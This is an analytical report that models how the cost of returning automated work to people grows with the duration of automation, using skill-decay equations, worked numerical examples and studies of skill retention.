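# Reversal costs that grow with the duration of automation

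## What it costs to hand a process back to people

Automation moves a process, such as inspecting car parts or settling insurance claims, from people to a machine. Sometimes an organisation later wants to reverse this because the machine performs worse than expected or its price rises. The reversal cost covers everything needed to return the process to people at its former output and quality, plus the output lost while they relearn the work. This cost may grow the longer the machine has run the process, because skills fade, experts leave, procedures go out of date and managers redesign the surrounding work.

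The carmaker Ford relied increasingly on automated systems to check quality, and the results fell short. In June 2026 Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly expected artificial intelligence and a set of design requirements to yield a high-quality product. By then about 350 veteran engineers were working on quality. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes engineers whom Ford had let go returning in June 2026, whereas *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026) spreads the change over the preceding three years and counts people hired or promoted as well as former employees. The difference matters because a company loses much more if it needs three years to assemble such a team than if it can recall its old inspectors within a month. Jim Farley, the chief executive, spoke of "hundreds and hundreds of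 millions" of dollars in relief on warranty and recall costs. That figure is Ford's gain from the engineers, and it is separate from the reversal cost, which includes finding them, paying their salaries, and the faults missed while the team was still forming.

### The parts of the cost

Some of the people who used to do the work are usually still there, but they have to relearn it. Until they regain their earlier speed and accuracy, they produce less, or their work is worse. In *AI Debris*, a study of what AI systems leave behind after their owners withdraw them, Frimpong (2026) observes that organisations often expect human capability to return once the system is gone, and argues that they may instead find that they have too few skilled staff, that unwritten practical knowledge has been lost, and that people no longer trust their own judgement.

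Other people have left, and the organisation must win them back or replace them. SHL, a company that sells staff assessments, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. According to SmarterArticles, 16% said that their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Of those, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% would not go back on any terms. The 8% probably understates refusals, because the survey covered only people in work and so missed anyone who had retired. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) puts the share of companies that tried to replace workers with AI and then rehired some of them, or regretted the decision, at roughly a third in some studies. That figure includes companies that regretted the decision without rehiring anyone, so it is only an upper limit on the share that rehired.

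Someone also has to update the manuals and training material, which describe the process as it was before automation. The organisation's records may need checking too, because staff often enter a system's classifications into them as if they were accurate, and later decisions rely on those entries.

Finally, managers who automate a step usually change the steps before and after it, such as who sees a case first, what counts as an exception, and which categories appear on the form. Frimpong holds that these changes often stay in place after the system is gone, so people end up working by hand in a workflow designed for software. He admits that his evidence for this is thin. One of his two cases is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then dropped, and there is no independently verified account of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards.

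The definition excludes two costs. The first is compensation for harm the software caused. Frimpong's other case is the Dutch tax administration, which used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The state would owe those families redress even if it had kept the software, so the redress is not a reversal cost. The second is the cost of matching the software's output. If a claims office settled 1,000 cases a day before automation and its software now settles 10,000, the reversal cost covers only a return to 1,000. Losing the capacity to settle the other 9,000 may be an excellent reason to stay automated, but it does not measure how hard it would be to go back.

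### Two windows

The duration of automation, T, is how long the machine has run the process, and R(T) is the reversal cost after that time. If R(T) is flat, an organisation has no reason to hurry. If it rises and then levels off, the damage is limited. If it jumps at some point, the organisation mainly needs to find out when.

Existing scoring methods tend to estimate the cost of reversal only once. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which roles should stay with people, includes a reversal score, which is the estimated cost of reintroducing human oversight divided by €500,000 and capped at 1. A role that would cost €250,000 to restore scores 0.5, while roles that would cost €500,000 and €5 million both score 1. The formula has no term for time, and it covers only oversight, which is easier to restore than the work itself. An assessor who repeated the estimate every year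 would still trace R(T) until the cost reached €500,000, when the score would reach 1.

A budget window is the longest duration of automation after which reversal still costs no more than a stated budget B. In symbols, it is the largest T for which the reversal cost R(T) ≤ B. Suppose that returning a claims desk to people would cost €200,000 after one year of automation, €400,000 after three and €500,000 after five, and would never cost more than €600,000. The window would then close after three years with a budget of €400,000 and never close with a budget of €600,000.

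The recovery window is the longest time a process can stay automated with human capability still able to rebuild through ordinary practice once the automation stops. Ordinary practice means that existing staff take up the work again and improve at it, without recruits or outside trainers. The definition does not take budget into account. The window closes only if there is a threshold of capability below which practice no longer outpaces loss.

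The budget window, during which an organisation can afford to reverse automation, may close before or after the recovery window, during which its people can still regain the skill. If skill always returns with practice, the recovery window never closes, but the cost of reversal may exceed a small budget within months. Where there is a threshold beyond which practice no longer restores the skill, a rich organisation can cross it and still restore the process by hiring people who learned the work elsewhere, provided such people exist. Some models of automation yield a budget window and others a recovery window, so a period of "cheap reversal" in one model may not correspond to anything in another.

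Both definitions leave out the delay between deciding to act and seeing an effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which concerns staff who check work alongside an automated checker, accounts for this delay by requiring a plan to show that the staff's ability will last until extra training or help takes effect. If trainers take six months to arrive and the machine keeps running meanwhile, the organisation must decide to act at least six months before its recovery window closes.

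An organisation can also misjudge R(T) if it wrongly believes it has kept a working manual fallback. *When Not to Automate* gives a role a lower risk score if a manual backup process exists. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for keeping services running when an AI component fails, is stricter. It counts human oversight as a control only if the human path has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who use the path often enough to keep it viable. Otherwise, it treats the fallback as "fictional", even if the register of controls lists it.

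### Duration, breadth and turnover

Breadth of automation is the share of an organisation's tasks that machines perform. An insurer that gave one minor type of claim to software eight years ago has automation of long duration but small breadth. To reverse it, the insurer has to revive one faded skill, and can perhaps spare a few people to do so. An insurer that automated nearly all its claims last spring has automation of short duration but large breadth. Its employees still remember the work, but it needs them to take back all of it at once, possibly after it has already cut staff.

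Staff turnover raises the cost of reversal on a different timescale from forgetting. If an organisation dismisses its experts on the day it automates, it faces the cost of replacing them immediately, before anyone has forgotten anything. If it keeps them but stops recruiting juniors, the cost appears years later, as the experts retire. *The Capability Transfer (2026)* simulates a firm in which AI alters the mix of junior and senior staff. In its baseline run, the time needed to produce a new senior employee roughly doubles by 2035. Keeping apprenticeships going visibly lowers quality, by an amount equal to 4% of the firm's tasks, but holds the number of seniors within two percent of what the firm needs through 2050. These results come from a calibrated model and have not been observed in a real firm. They do show how the cost can rise even if no individual forgets anything. They also suggest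 that a manager might miss the rise because the wage saving appears at once, while the longer training time appears in no account.

Regular practice slows the loss of skill but does not replace experts who retire, and apprenticeships do little for an expert who has stopped practising. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI agents, recommends both. It proposes deliberately giving some tasks to people, at a small loss of efficiency, so that they keep their skills, and assigning work partly according to what junior staff need to learn.

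Estimates of R(T) from real organisations need to separate the effect of duration from the effects of how much was automated and how many staff left. The firms that automated earliest may also have automated the most and lost the most staff. In that case, a simple plot of cost against years would attribute costs caused by redundancies to duration.

### Unable and unwilling

An outside observer cannot tell whether an organisation keeps a process automated because it cannot hand it back to people or because it does not want to.

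*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) gives a pure example of a firm that does not wish to hand a process back to people. In its model, a firm compares the cost of a person with the cost of an AI agent for each task and chooses the lower. Each cost is the direct expense plus a risk penalty, which is the risk the person or agent brings multiplied by λ, a measure of how much the firm minds risk. Because the total cost is a weighted sum, splitting a task never beats giving all of it to the cheaper side, so even a small difference in cost moves the whole task.

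One corollary, "Irreversibility of Automation", assumes that the AI's total cost never rises, that the person's cost and the firm's constraints stay fixed, and that switching costs are negligible. Suppose the person costs 100 a year and the AI costs 90 on the day it takes over. On every later day the AI costs 90 or less and the person still costs 100, so the firm never moves the task back. It stays with the AI only because it prefers the lower cost. Going back would be free on any of those days, so R(T) is zero throughout.

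Banerjee and Singh say that the result is conditional, and that better-trained people, a riskier AI, new regulation or non-negligible switching costs could each undo it. A cost of adopting the AI could indeed matter, by delaying the handover, but a cost of leaving it makes a return even less likely. The assumption of a fixed human cost matters more, because it excludes the change that reversal cost describes. A person who has not done the task for five years no longer offers the firm the same work for 100.

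The difference shows when conditions turn against the machine. Let the AI's cost rise above the person's, and let the firm expect to need the process for H more years. Returning saves the difference in cost every year and takes R(T) once, so, leaving interest aside, it pays only if

(AI's yearly cost − person's yearly cost) × H > R(T).

If R(T) is zero, the firm returns to people as soon as the AI costs more than 100. If R(T) is 200 and H is five years, it returns only when the AI costs more than 140. If a few more years of automation raise R(T) to 300, that threshold rises to 160. When the AI costs between 100 and the threshold, a firm sticks with whichever it already uses, people or AI. This is hysteresis, a change that persists after its cause has gone, and a few years of low AI prices can be enough to produce it.

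A legal ban on the machine would quickly distinguish firms that are unwilling to return the task to people from firms that are unable to. An unwilling firm would put people back on the task and earn less, while an unable one would have to stop, or turn out poor work, until it had rebuilt its staff. Unwillingness can also turn into inability. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that the better the automated checker, the less extra human skill reduces errors while the checker is running, so an organisation may end up keeping a weaker reserve of that skill.

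Economists call the expense of changing from one supplier or technology to another a switching cost. Switching costs are a classic explanation of lock-in and usually come from investment in equipment or training. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, describes skill loss as an unusual switching cost, one that is zero when users adopt AI but applies when they stop, and that grows with the time they have spent using it.

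### Why the question reaches beyond single firms

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider the same handover across a whole society. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well in large part because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI comes to do that work more cheaply, economies and states will need people less and have less incentive to look after human interests. The paper warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. Competition makes institutions unwilling to go back, since those that keep people in the work lose ground to those that do not. Rising reversal costs also weaken people's bargaining power, because a threat to withdraw from the machine and do the work themselves is credible only while they still could.

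The argument is conceptual and gives no dates. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question, and Moon and Boudreaux of the research institute RAND, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a mechanism that affects where measurement of R(T) should begin. Once a task looks likely to pass to AI, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it. This "anticipatory disinvestment" starts before AI does any of the work, so the reversal cost may already be rising at T = 0.

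## One worker out of practice: a cost that rises, then levels off

The simplest reversal cost arises when one worker hands a task to a machine, stays in the job, and later takes the task back. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model such a worker to study how much AI a firm should use when using it wears skill away. They mention reversal only briefly, but their rule for how skill changes is enough to work out part of R(T). The equations below come from the April 2026 version. According to *The Capability Transfer*, which extends the model to two generations of workers, Caosun and Aral have since revised that version.

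### How the model works

The worker's output is

y = (1 − u)S + [α + βS − γu]u

S is the worker's skill, measured by unaided performance, and u is the share of the work given to AI, from 0 to 1. The first term is the worker's own contribution, which shrinks as u rises. The bracket is AI's contribution. In it, α is the skill-neutral gain, which AI adds whoever uses it, β measures how much more AI adds when the worker is more skilled, and γ represents diminishing returns, since each further piece of work given to AI helps a little less than the one before.

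Skill changes according to

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

S̄ ("S-bar") is the worker's potential, the skill level they eventually reach by practicing without AI. κ is the yearly rate of learning and forgetting. The first term is practice, which builds skill only through the share of the work the worker still does. The second is forgetting, which removes a fixed fraction of the remaining skill. Without AI, the two balance at S = S̄. If AI does half the work, skill settles at half of S̄, and if AI does everything, skill decays towards zero.

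### From lost skill to lost output

The reversal cost below is this report's own calculation from that law, not a result from Caosun and Aral. Suppose the machine takes over the whole task (u = 1) from a worker at full skill. Practice stops, and after T years skill has fallen to S̄e^(−κT), a shortfall of S̄(1 − e^(−κT)).

The firm then switches the machine off. With u = 0 the law becomes dS/dt = κ(S̄ − S), so the shortfall closes at rate κ, and t years after the return it is S̄(1 − e^(−κT))e^(−κt). A worker without AI produces exactly S, so this is also the shortfall in output. Adding it up over all the years after the return gives the output lost while relearning:

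R(T) = (S̄/κ)(1 − e^(−κT))

The formula leaves out hiring, new manuals and the redesign of surrounding work, and it gives a lost month the same weight whether it falls this year or in five years.

Let S̄ = 1, so that one unit is a year's output at full skill, and let κ = 0.3 a year, a value Caosun and Aral use as an illustration and did not measure. The cost is then 0.86 years of output after one year of automation, 1.98 after three and 3.17 after ten, and never exceeds 3.33. After one year of automation, the worker retains 74% of full skill and needs a little over three years of practice to get back to 90%.

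Each further month of automation adds less to the reversal cost than the month before, because the worker has less skill left to lose. In the first weeks, a month of automation leads to about a month of lost output later on. After three years, an extra month adds about 0.4 months of lost output, and after ten years 0.05. Reversing quickly therefore saves a firm a good deal of relearning in the first year of automation, but almost none after ten years.

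People may not relearn at the speed at which they forget, and Caosun and Aral allow for two separate rates in a footnote. Let skill fall at a forgetting rate κf while the machine runs, and let the shortfall close at a relearning rate κr once the worker is back. The cost becomes

R(T) = (S̄/κr)(1 − e^(−κf·T))

As T grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the cost approaches S̄/κr. The relearning rate therefore affects the limit, and the forgetting rate affects how quickly the cost approaches it. The table shows the effect of tripling one rate at a time, with costs in years of output. The last column gives the budget window for a budget of one year's output.

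| Forgetting rate | Relearning rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Ceiling | Budget window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.98 | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.98 | 3.11 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.4 years |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 7.7 years |

For a budget B, the window closes at T = −ln(1 − κr·B/S̄)/κf. If κr·B is at least S̄, it never closes. If a worker relearns at a rate of 1 per year or faster, the firm never loses more than a year of that worker's output, however long the machine has run.

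### Why the recovery window stays open

The model has a budget window but no deadline for recovering skill. Caosun and Aral note that if AI use stops, skill recovers towards S̄ with a half-life of ln 2/κ, or about 2.3 years at κ = 0.3. Recovery requires only that the worker go back to unassisted practice, whether automation has lasted one year or thirty.

The paper does contain a threshold of skill, but it is not a point of no return. It arises when β is well below 1, which means that AI helps weak workers much more than strong ones. A weak worker then uses AI heavily, loses skill, has even more reason to use it, and ends with no skill at all. A strong worker barely uses it and reaches full potential. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, the threshold is a third of potential. Workers on either side of it diverge because their best level of AI use differs, while the rule for how skill changes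 is the same for both. A worker who has fallen to zero is unwilling to return to manual work, but would start to regain skill if the firm took the tool away.

### Why a firm that foresees the loss may still automate

The firm in the model knows exactly how much skill it will lose and may still adopt AI, because the gain comes at once and the loss builds up slowly. The case β = 1, in which every worker gains equally from AI, shows this most simply. Giving AI a little more of the work raises output immediately by α for each unit of u. It also lowers skill by S̄ for each unit, but none of that loss has happened on the first day, and only after many years has nearly all of it happened. A firm that discounts the future at a rate δ values the permanent gain at α/δ and the slowly arriving loss at κS̄/(δ(δ + κ)). Adoption pays if

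α > κS̄/(δ + κ)

With κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and S̄ = 1, the firm adopts once α, the skill-neutral gain, exceeds 0.75. In the long run, after the full loss has occurred, output is below its old level unless α exceeds 2S̄ − κS̄/(δ + κ), which is 1.25. If α lies between 0.75 and 1.25, adoption is rational but eventually leaves the worker less productive than before. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss.

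The upper limit of 1.25 applies when diminishing returns are strong enough for the firm to keep part of the work with the worker. If they are weak, say γ = 0.15, the firm automates the whole task once α reaches 1.05, and the long-run loss disappears above 1.15. Full automation then leaves the firm worse off only when α is between 1.05 and 1.15.

The loss can be small and late. If α = 1 and γ = 1 and the firm gives AI an eighth of the work, output rises by 11% on the first day. Skill then drifts down towards 0.875. Output stays above its old level for about seven years, so a manager who looked only at output would see nothing wrong in that time. Output eventually settles 1.6% below its old level. Discounted at 10% a year, the early gain outweighs the permanent loss.

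Reversal costs less when the worker has kept part of the task. With β = 1, the cost formula is multiplied by u, so if only an eighth of the work was automated, the ceiling is 0.42 years of output instead of 3.33.

### Short horizons and the augmentation trap

A manager who expects to leave in three years cares less about skill that will be missing in year seven than a worker planning a ten-year career does. Caosun and Aral give the manager a discount rate of 0.33 and the worker a rate of 0.10. Using the manager's rate in the same formulas widens the range of steady-state loss from 0.75–1.25 to 0.48–1.52. The manager adopts weaker tools than the worker would and uses every tool more.

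In the worked case, the three-year manager gives AI 26% of the work instead of an eighth. Long-run output settles 7% below its old level instead of 1.6%, and the ceiling on the reversal cost doubles to 0.87 years of output. The worker, still discounting at 10%, is now slightly worse off over a whole career than if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only when someone else's choice of AI use leaves the worker with lower lifetime welfare than they would have had without AI. A worker who chooses freely and bears all the consequences cannot fall into the trap, because not using AI is always an option. The trap can also occur without a short horizon if the firm ignores some of the value that skill has for the worker, such as the ability to get a job elsewhere.

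Under the adoption rule, firms in the model are readiest to automate the work that would cost them most to take back after a long time. Slow learning raises the ceiling S̄/κ but lowers the threshold for adoption, because skill that is slow to build is also slow to fade, so the loss comes later. With κ = 0.1, which Caosun and Aral associate with expertise that takes roughly a decade to build, the ceiling is ten years' output, and a firm planning over ten years adopts once α exceeds 0.5. With κ = 1, the ceiling is one year's output and the threshold is 0.91.

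This calculation gives no value to being able to go back, because the decision-maker expects AI to remain available on the same terms forever. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) drops that assumption and considers a worker who must do the task alone whenever AI is unavailable. The best policy is then to use AI whenever possible for some tasks and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast skill deteriorates and how often AI is available. For the same reason, a firm that thought it would probably be forced to go back would automate less than Caosun and Aral's firm does.

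Long-run losses arise in more than one model. Caosun and Aral prove more generally that a small amount of AI use lowers long-run output if its immediate gain is positive but smaller than the output eventually lost through lower skill. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that more AI lowers long-run skill, but in their model output falls only if memory decays fast enough.

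### How well the assumptions hold

**The worker stays.** We assume that the worker who relearns the task is the one who used to do it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026. It also reports that 30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with their employer for ten years or more. If that national share applied to an office that automated the task ten years ago, about seven in ten of its staff age 25 and over would never have done the task there by hand.

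Under the law of skill, a complete beginner and a person who has forgotten everything both start from S = 0. Replacing people who leave with beginners therefore doesn't change the ceiling on the cost, but the cost approaches it sooner. As a rough estimate, if people leave at a constant rate of about 17% a year, which gives a median tenure of 4.1 years, that rate adds to the forgetting rate, and the budget window shrinks from 1.2 years to about nine months. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that beginners can learn the work with nobody left to teach them. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that apprenticeships need experienced practitioners and that their model has only one worker.

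The model uses a single rate, κ, for every skill, which is plainly wrong for physical skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effect sizes, estimates that people lose half their gains from training after about 6.5 months without use for accuracy and 13 months for speed. In the model, at κ = 0.3, this takes 28 months. If forgetting were as fast as the meta-analysis estimates and relearning stayed at 0.3, the one-year budget would run out after three to seven months.

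Relearning can be much faster than forgetting. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. Their median time for the task had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes. On a second attempt about five minutes later, they were back to their old speed, but the quality of their work had only partly recovered. Schildt and colleagues point out that some of the apparent loss may have been due to the lack of a warm-up. People who learned a skill in eight hours might also be expected to relearn it within hours, so the study provides little evidence about how quickly an inspector with fifteen years' experience would relearn theirs.

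The difference between speed and quality matters more than either figure, because the part of a skill that returns most slowly accounts for most of the reversal cost. Suppose half of a worker's output depends on an ability relearned at a rate of 3 a year and half on one relearned at 0.3. The ceiling on the cost is 0.5/3 + 0.5/0.3, or 1.83 years of output. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.61, a third of the true figure. A quick recovery of speed in the first week back is therefore a poor guide to the total cost.

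**Loss is smooth and starts at once.** In the model, skill fades fastest on the first day, but some measurements suggest a delay. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, collects studies in which skill at airway management and defibrillation declined four to six months after training, while skill at inserting catheters for dialysis declined only after a year. If a skill holds steady for a period d before fading, R(T) stays at zero for that period and the whole curve shifts right by d. For the catheter skill, the 1.2-year window would become about 2.2 years. But a small study can easily miss a slight early decline, so some of these delays may only mark when the loss became large enough to detect. Some studies in the review also disagree about how far skill falls, and one reports complete loss after six months.

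The model assumes that **AI use always erodes skill**, which Caosun and Aral list as a limitation. A worker who hands over routine coding may become better at system design, and the model doesn't include that new skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators improved their operational and problem-solving skills. These are good evidence against assuming that every tool erodes skill, but they concern partial use, where people keep working on the problems. They provide little evidence about the case u = 1, in which nobody does the task at all.

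Between these cases, how fast workers forget depends on the machine's reliability. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers learn both from engaging with AI-assisted cases and from doing the work themselves when the AI fails. As failures become rarer, the firm has to keep its workers more engaged to hold their skill steady. In such a model, an improving machine would speed up forgetting even if its share of the work stayed the same, and a budget window estimated from the first year's forgetting rate would be too long.

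Nobody has yet tested the law of skill on workers who used AI for years. Caosun and Aral checked their distinction between α and β against existing experiments on AI and productivity, and it separated the studies in which weaker workers gained most from those in which stronger workers did. They point out that this does not test the predictions about erosion, which would require following the same workers over time. They propose randomly assigning workers different amounts of AI and measuring their unaided performance every six months, which would yield κf. Measuring κr as well would require taking the AI away again and continuing to test the workers.

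## Capability that stops rebuilding below a threshold

In Caosun and Aral's model, practice adds the same amount of skill no matter how little the worker has left. But people may need existing skill to rebuild skill, so a long enough period of automation could leave them with too little to start from. Battu (2026) models this possibility in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*.

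### How the threshold arises

The model follows one quantity, adaptive capacity z, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the ability of a person or an organisation to deal with problems outside the usual routine. It changes according to

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is exploratory practice, meaning how much of the searching, testing and diagnosing people still do themselves. The first term is rebuilding, at a speed set by η. The second is forgetting, at a rate ρ that practice slows down. AI use has an intensity a between 0 and 1 and lowers practice, so that s = s0 − αa. (α and γ do not mean what they mean in Caosun and Aral's equations.)

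The exponent γ sets how strongly rebuilding depends on remaining capacity. Battu assumes that γ is above 1 because rebuilding needs mentors, working routines and prior skill together, all of which decline as capacity falls. With γ = 2, halving a low level of capacity cuts the rate of rebuilding to about a quarter but the rate of forgetting only to a half, so below some level capacity is lost faster than it is rebuilt.

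The paper's illustrative values, which Battu did not fit to data, are η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s0 = 0.85 and α = 0.6. Without AI, each unit of capacity then rebuilds at a rate of 3.4z(1 − z) and fades at a rate of 0.15. The two rates balance at z = 0.954 and at z = 0.046, and z = 0 is a third steady state because capacity can only rebuild from existing capacity. Capacity above 0.046 moves towards 0.954. Capacity below 0.046 shrinks to zero even though people practise as much as they did before automation.

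AI use weakens rebuilding and speeds up forgetting, which brings the two positive steady states closer together. At an intensity of 0.5, they lie at z = 0.713 and z = 0.287. At 0.583, they meet at z = 0.5 and disappear in a saddle-node (or fold) bifurcation. Above that intensity, capacity falls towards zero from any starting level.

### Whether rebuilding really depends on skill this strongly

The threshold exists only because γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, rebuilding per unit of capacity grows without limit as capacity approaches zero, so even a tiny remaining capacity recovers. For three values of γ, with everything else in the law unchanged, the table gives the capacity at which an organisation eventually settles.

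| γ | No AI | AI intensity 0.5 | AI intensity 1 | After a late withdrawal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.48 | Returns to 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Returns to 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 | Returns to 0.95 only from above 0.046 |

An organisation that has not yet automated cannot learn γ from its own records, because all three rows start at almost the same level.

By contrast, the Ben-Porath model, economists' standard account of how individuals acquire skill, assumes strictly diminishing returns in producing skill (García and Heckman, 2023, *The Ben-Porath Model and Beyond*). Data do little to confirm this assumption. In *The Human Capital Production Function*, Gao, Keane and colleagues (2026) show that the standard version fits almost equally well with very different parameter values. They also estimate a more flexible version from US household survey data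 and do find diminishing returns, but to hours of work, whereas γ describes returns to the skill a person already has.

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal support Battu's side, arguing that a firm needs related knowledge to take in new knowledge. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it no longer recognises what matters and partly because each later step costs more.

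This evidence shows only that prior skill helps, which is true for any γ above zero. A threshold exists only if halving the remaining skill cuts the speed of rebuilding by more than half. Lockout also depends on the field continuing to change, so a claims desk whose rules have barely changed in ten years would be less exposed to it.

*Threshold Externalities in Economic Development* (Azariadis and Drazen, 1990) derives several stable levels of development for a national economy by assuming that the returns to human capital increase with how skilled other people are. A worker with skilled colleagues may likewise relearn smoothly while a department that has lost all its experts does not, so a threshold is more plausible for whole departments than for single workers.

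An experiment could tell the cases apart by measuring how fast capacity grows, relative to its current level, after people return to the work. With γ = 2, this rate is 0.16 per time unit at z = 0.1 and 0.56 at z = 0.3, so the people who have lost most recover most slowly. With γ = 1, the rates are 2.9 and 2.2, so the order reverses. Battu proposes giving teams the same AI for different lengths of time, withdrawing it, and randomly assigning some of them to retraining. Another proposed experiment brings teams to the same final level of AI use by different routes. If only current use matters, the teams should perform equally well on unfamiliar tasks.

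To detect a threshold, such a study would need some teams that had lost most of their capacity. It would also need whole teams, including mentors, to go out of practice, because a worker who returns to skilled colleagues can draw on their skills.

### How long the recovery window stays open

The recovery window closes when capacity falls to 0.046, the threshold that applies once the organisation has withdrawn the AI and practice is back at s0. Battu does not calculate this time, but it follows from the law. It is the time that capacity takes to fall from 0.954 to 0.046 while the AI is in use:

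T = ∫ dz / [ρ(1 − s)z − ηs·z²(1 − z)], from z = 0.046 to z = 0.954

For γ = 2 the integral has an exact solution. Write zH for 0.954, zL for 0.046, and d² for ρ(1 − s)/(ηs) − ¼. Then

T = [ln(zH/zL) + (1/d)·arctan((zH − ½)/d)] / (ρ(1 − s))

At full AI intensity, s is 0.25 and d is 0.707. The logarithm is 3.03 and the other term is 0.81. Their sum divided by 0.75 is 5.1.

| AI intensity | Practice left (s) | Long-run capacity | Recovery window |
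|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | Never closes |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0 | 32.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.1 |

One time unit is 1/ρ, the time capacity takes to fall to 37% of its starting level if nobody practises. At ρ = 0.3 a year, Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate, the window lasts 38 years at an intensity of 0.7 and 17 years at 1.0. If unpractised capacity halves in 6.5 months, as accuracy does in the meta-analysis of procedural skills, the windows last nine and four years. Both conversions assume that the rate of rebuilding changes in proportion to the rate of forgetting.

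The window is long just above the collapse point because capacity stays near 0.5 for a long time, where rebuilding almost offsets forgetting. In *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) derive a general rule for systems that pass a fold and turn back, using the Indian monsoon as their example. The time a system can safely spend beyond the fold is inversely proportional to the square root of how far beyond it goes. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) adds that the safe time shrinks faster than this when the system goes far beyond the fold.

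The windows in the table roughly follow the same pattern, although the rule is for slow changes and the calculation assumes sudden ones. An intensity of 0.7 is seven times as far above the collapse point as 0.6, and its window is 2.8 times shorter, close to the square root of seven (2.6). From 0.7 to 1.0, the distance above the collapse point grows 3.6 times and the window becomes 2.3 times shorter, which is more than the square root of 3.6 (1.9).

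The reversal cost also follows from the law if unaided output is proportional to capacity. When people return to the work at capacity z, the output they lose while rebuilding is

R = [1/(ηs0·zL)] · ln[(z/(z − zL)) · ((zH − zL)/zH)]

At full AI intensity, the reversal cost is 0.25 units of full output after one time unit of automation, 0.65 after two, 1.5 after three, 3.7 after four and 16 after five, and it has no finite value after 5.1. Each further time unit adds more to it than the one before, whereas in Caosun and Aral's model each adds less. An organisation willing to lose at most one unit of output would have to reverse automation within 2.5 time units, about half the recovery window. At an intensity of 0.5, which is below the collapse point, the reversal cost levels off at 0.11 units.

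These figures depend heavily on how fast people rebuild capability. If η is 1 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 0.046 to 0.23, collapse begins at an AI intensity of only 0.08, and the window at full intensity shrinks from 5.1 units to 1.75.

### After the window has closed

Suppose an organisation switches off its AI when capacity is 0.04. Practice returns to 0.85, but capacity keeps falling because rebuilding adds 0.0052 per time unit while forgetting removes 0.0060. At a capacity of 0.05, rebuilding would add 0.0081 and forgetting would remove 0.0075, so the organisation would recover. The first case shows hysteresis, because the loss caused by AI use remains after that use returns to zero.

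Battu concludes that an organisation below the threshold must either raise capacity above it or lower the threshold. Hiring and retraining raise capacity, while more practice or better mentoring lowers the threshold. Raising s to 0.95 lowers it to 0.013, and doubling η lowers it to 0.023. The organisation can end these measures once capacity has passed 0.046.

Letting capacity fall to just above the threshold would save less than it seems to, because recovery from there is very slow. Capacity takes 12 time units to climb from 0.06 to 0.9, compared with 5.7 units from 0.10 and 1.2 from 0.5.

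The claim of irreversibility depends heavily on the fact that Battu's law includes no capability from outside. If recruits trained elsewhere added even 0.002 of full capacity per time unit, the threshold would disappear, though recovery from zero would still take more than 80 units. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) includes a small term of this kind in a similar threshold model, so recovery from near zero is extremely slow rather than impossible. A larger intake would speed recovery greatly if the recruits could use their skills at once. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that they can where the work depends on firm-specific knowledge, such as routines and whom to ask, which newcomers acquire only by working there.

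### Why routine output hides the approach

While the AI does the routine work, output reflects the AI's quality, so a loss of human capacity goes unnoticed. Human capacity matters when the routine stops working and people have to find another. Battu models this search as escape from a valley in a landscape of possible methods, with a barrier ΔV that is higher the more the new method differs from the old. The rate of escape is roughly proportional to exp(−k/z), where z is human capacity and k grows with the barrier. If capacity falls from 0.954 to 0.5, a change with k = 1 becomes 61% less likely in any given period, and one with k = 3 becomes 94% less likely.

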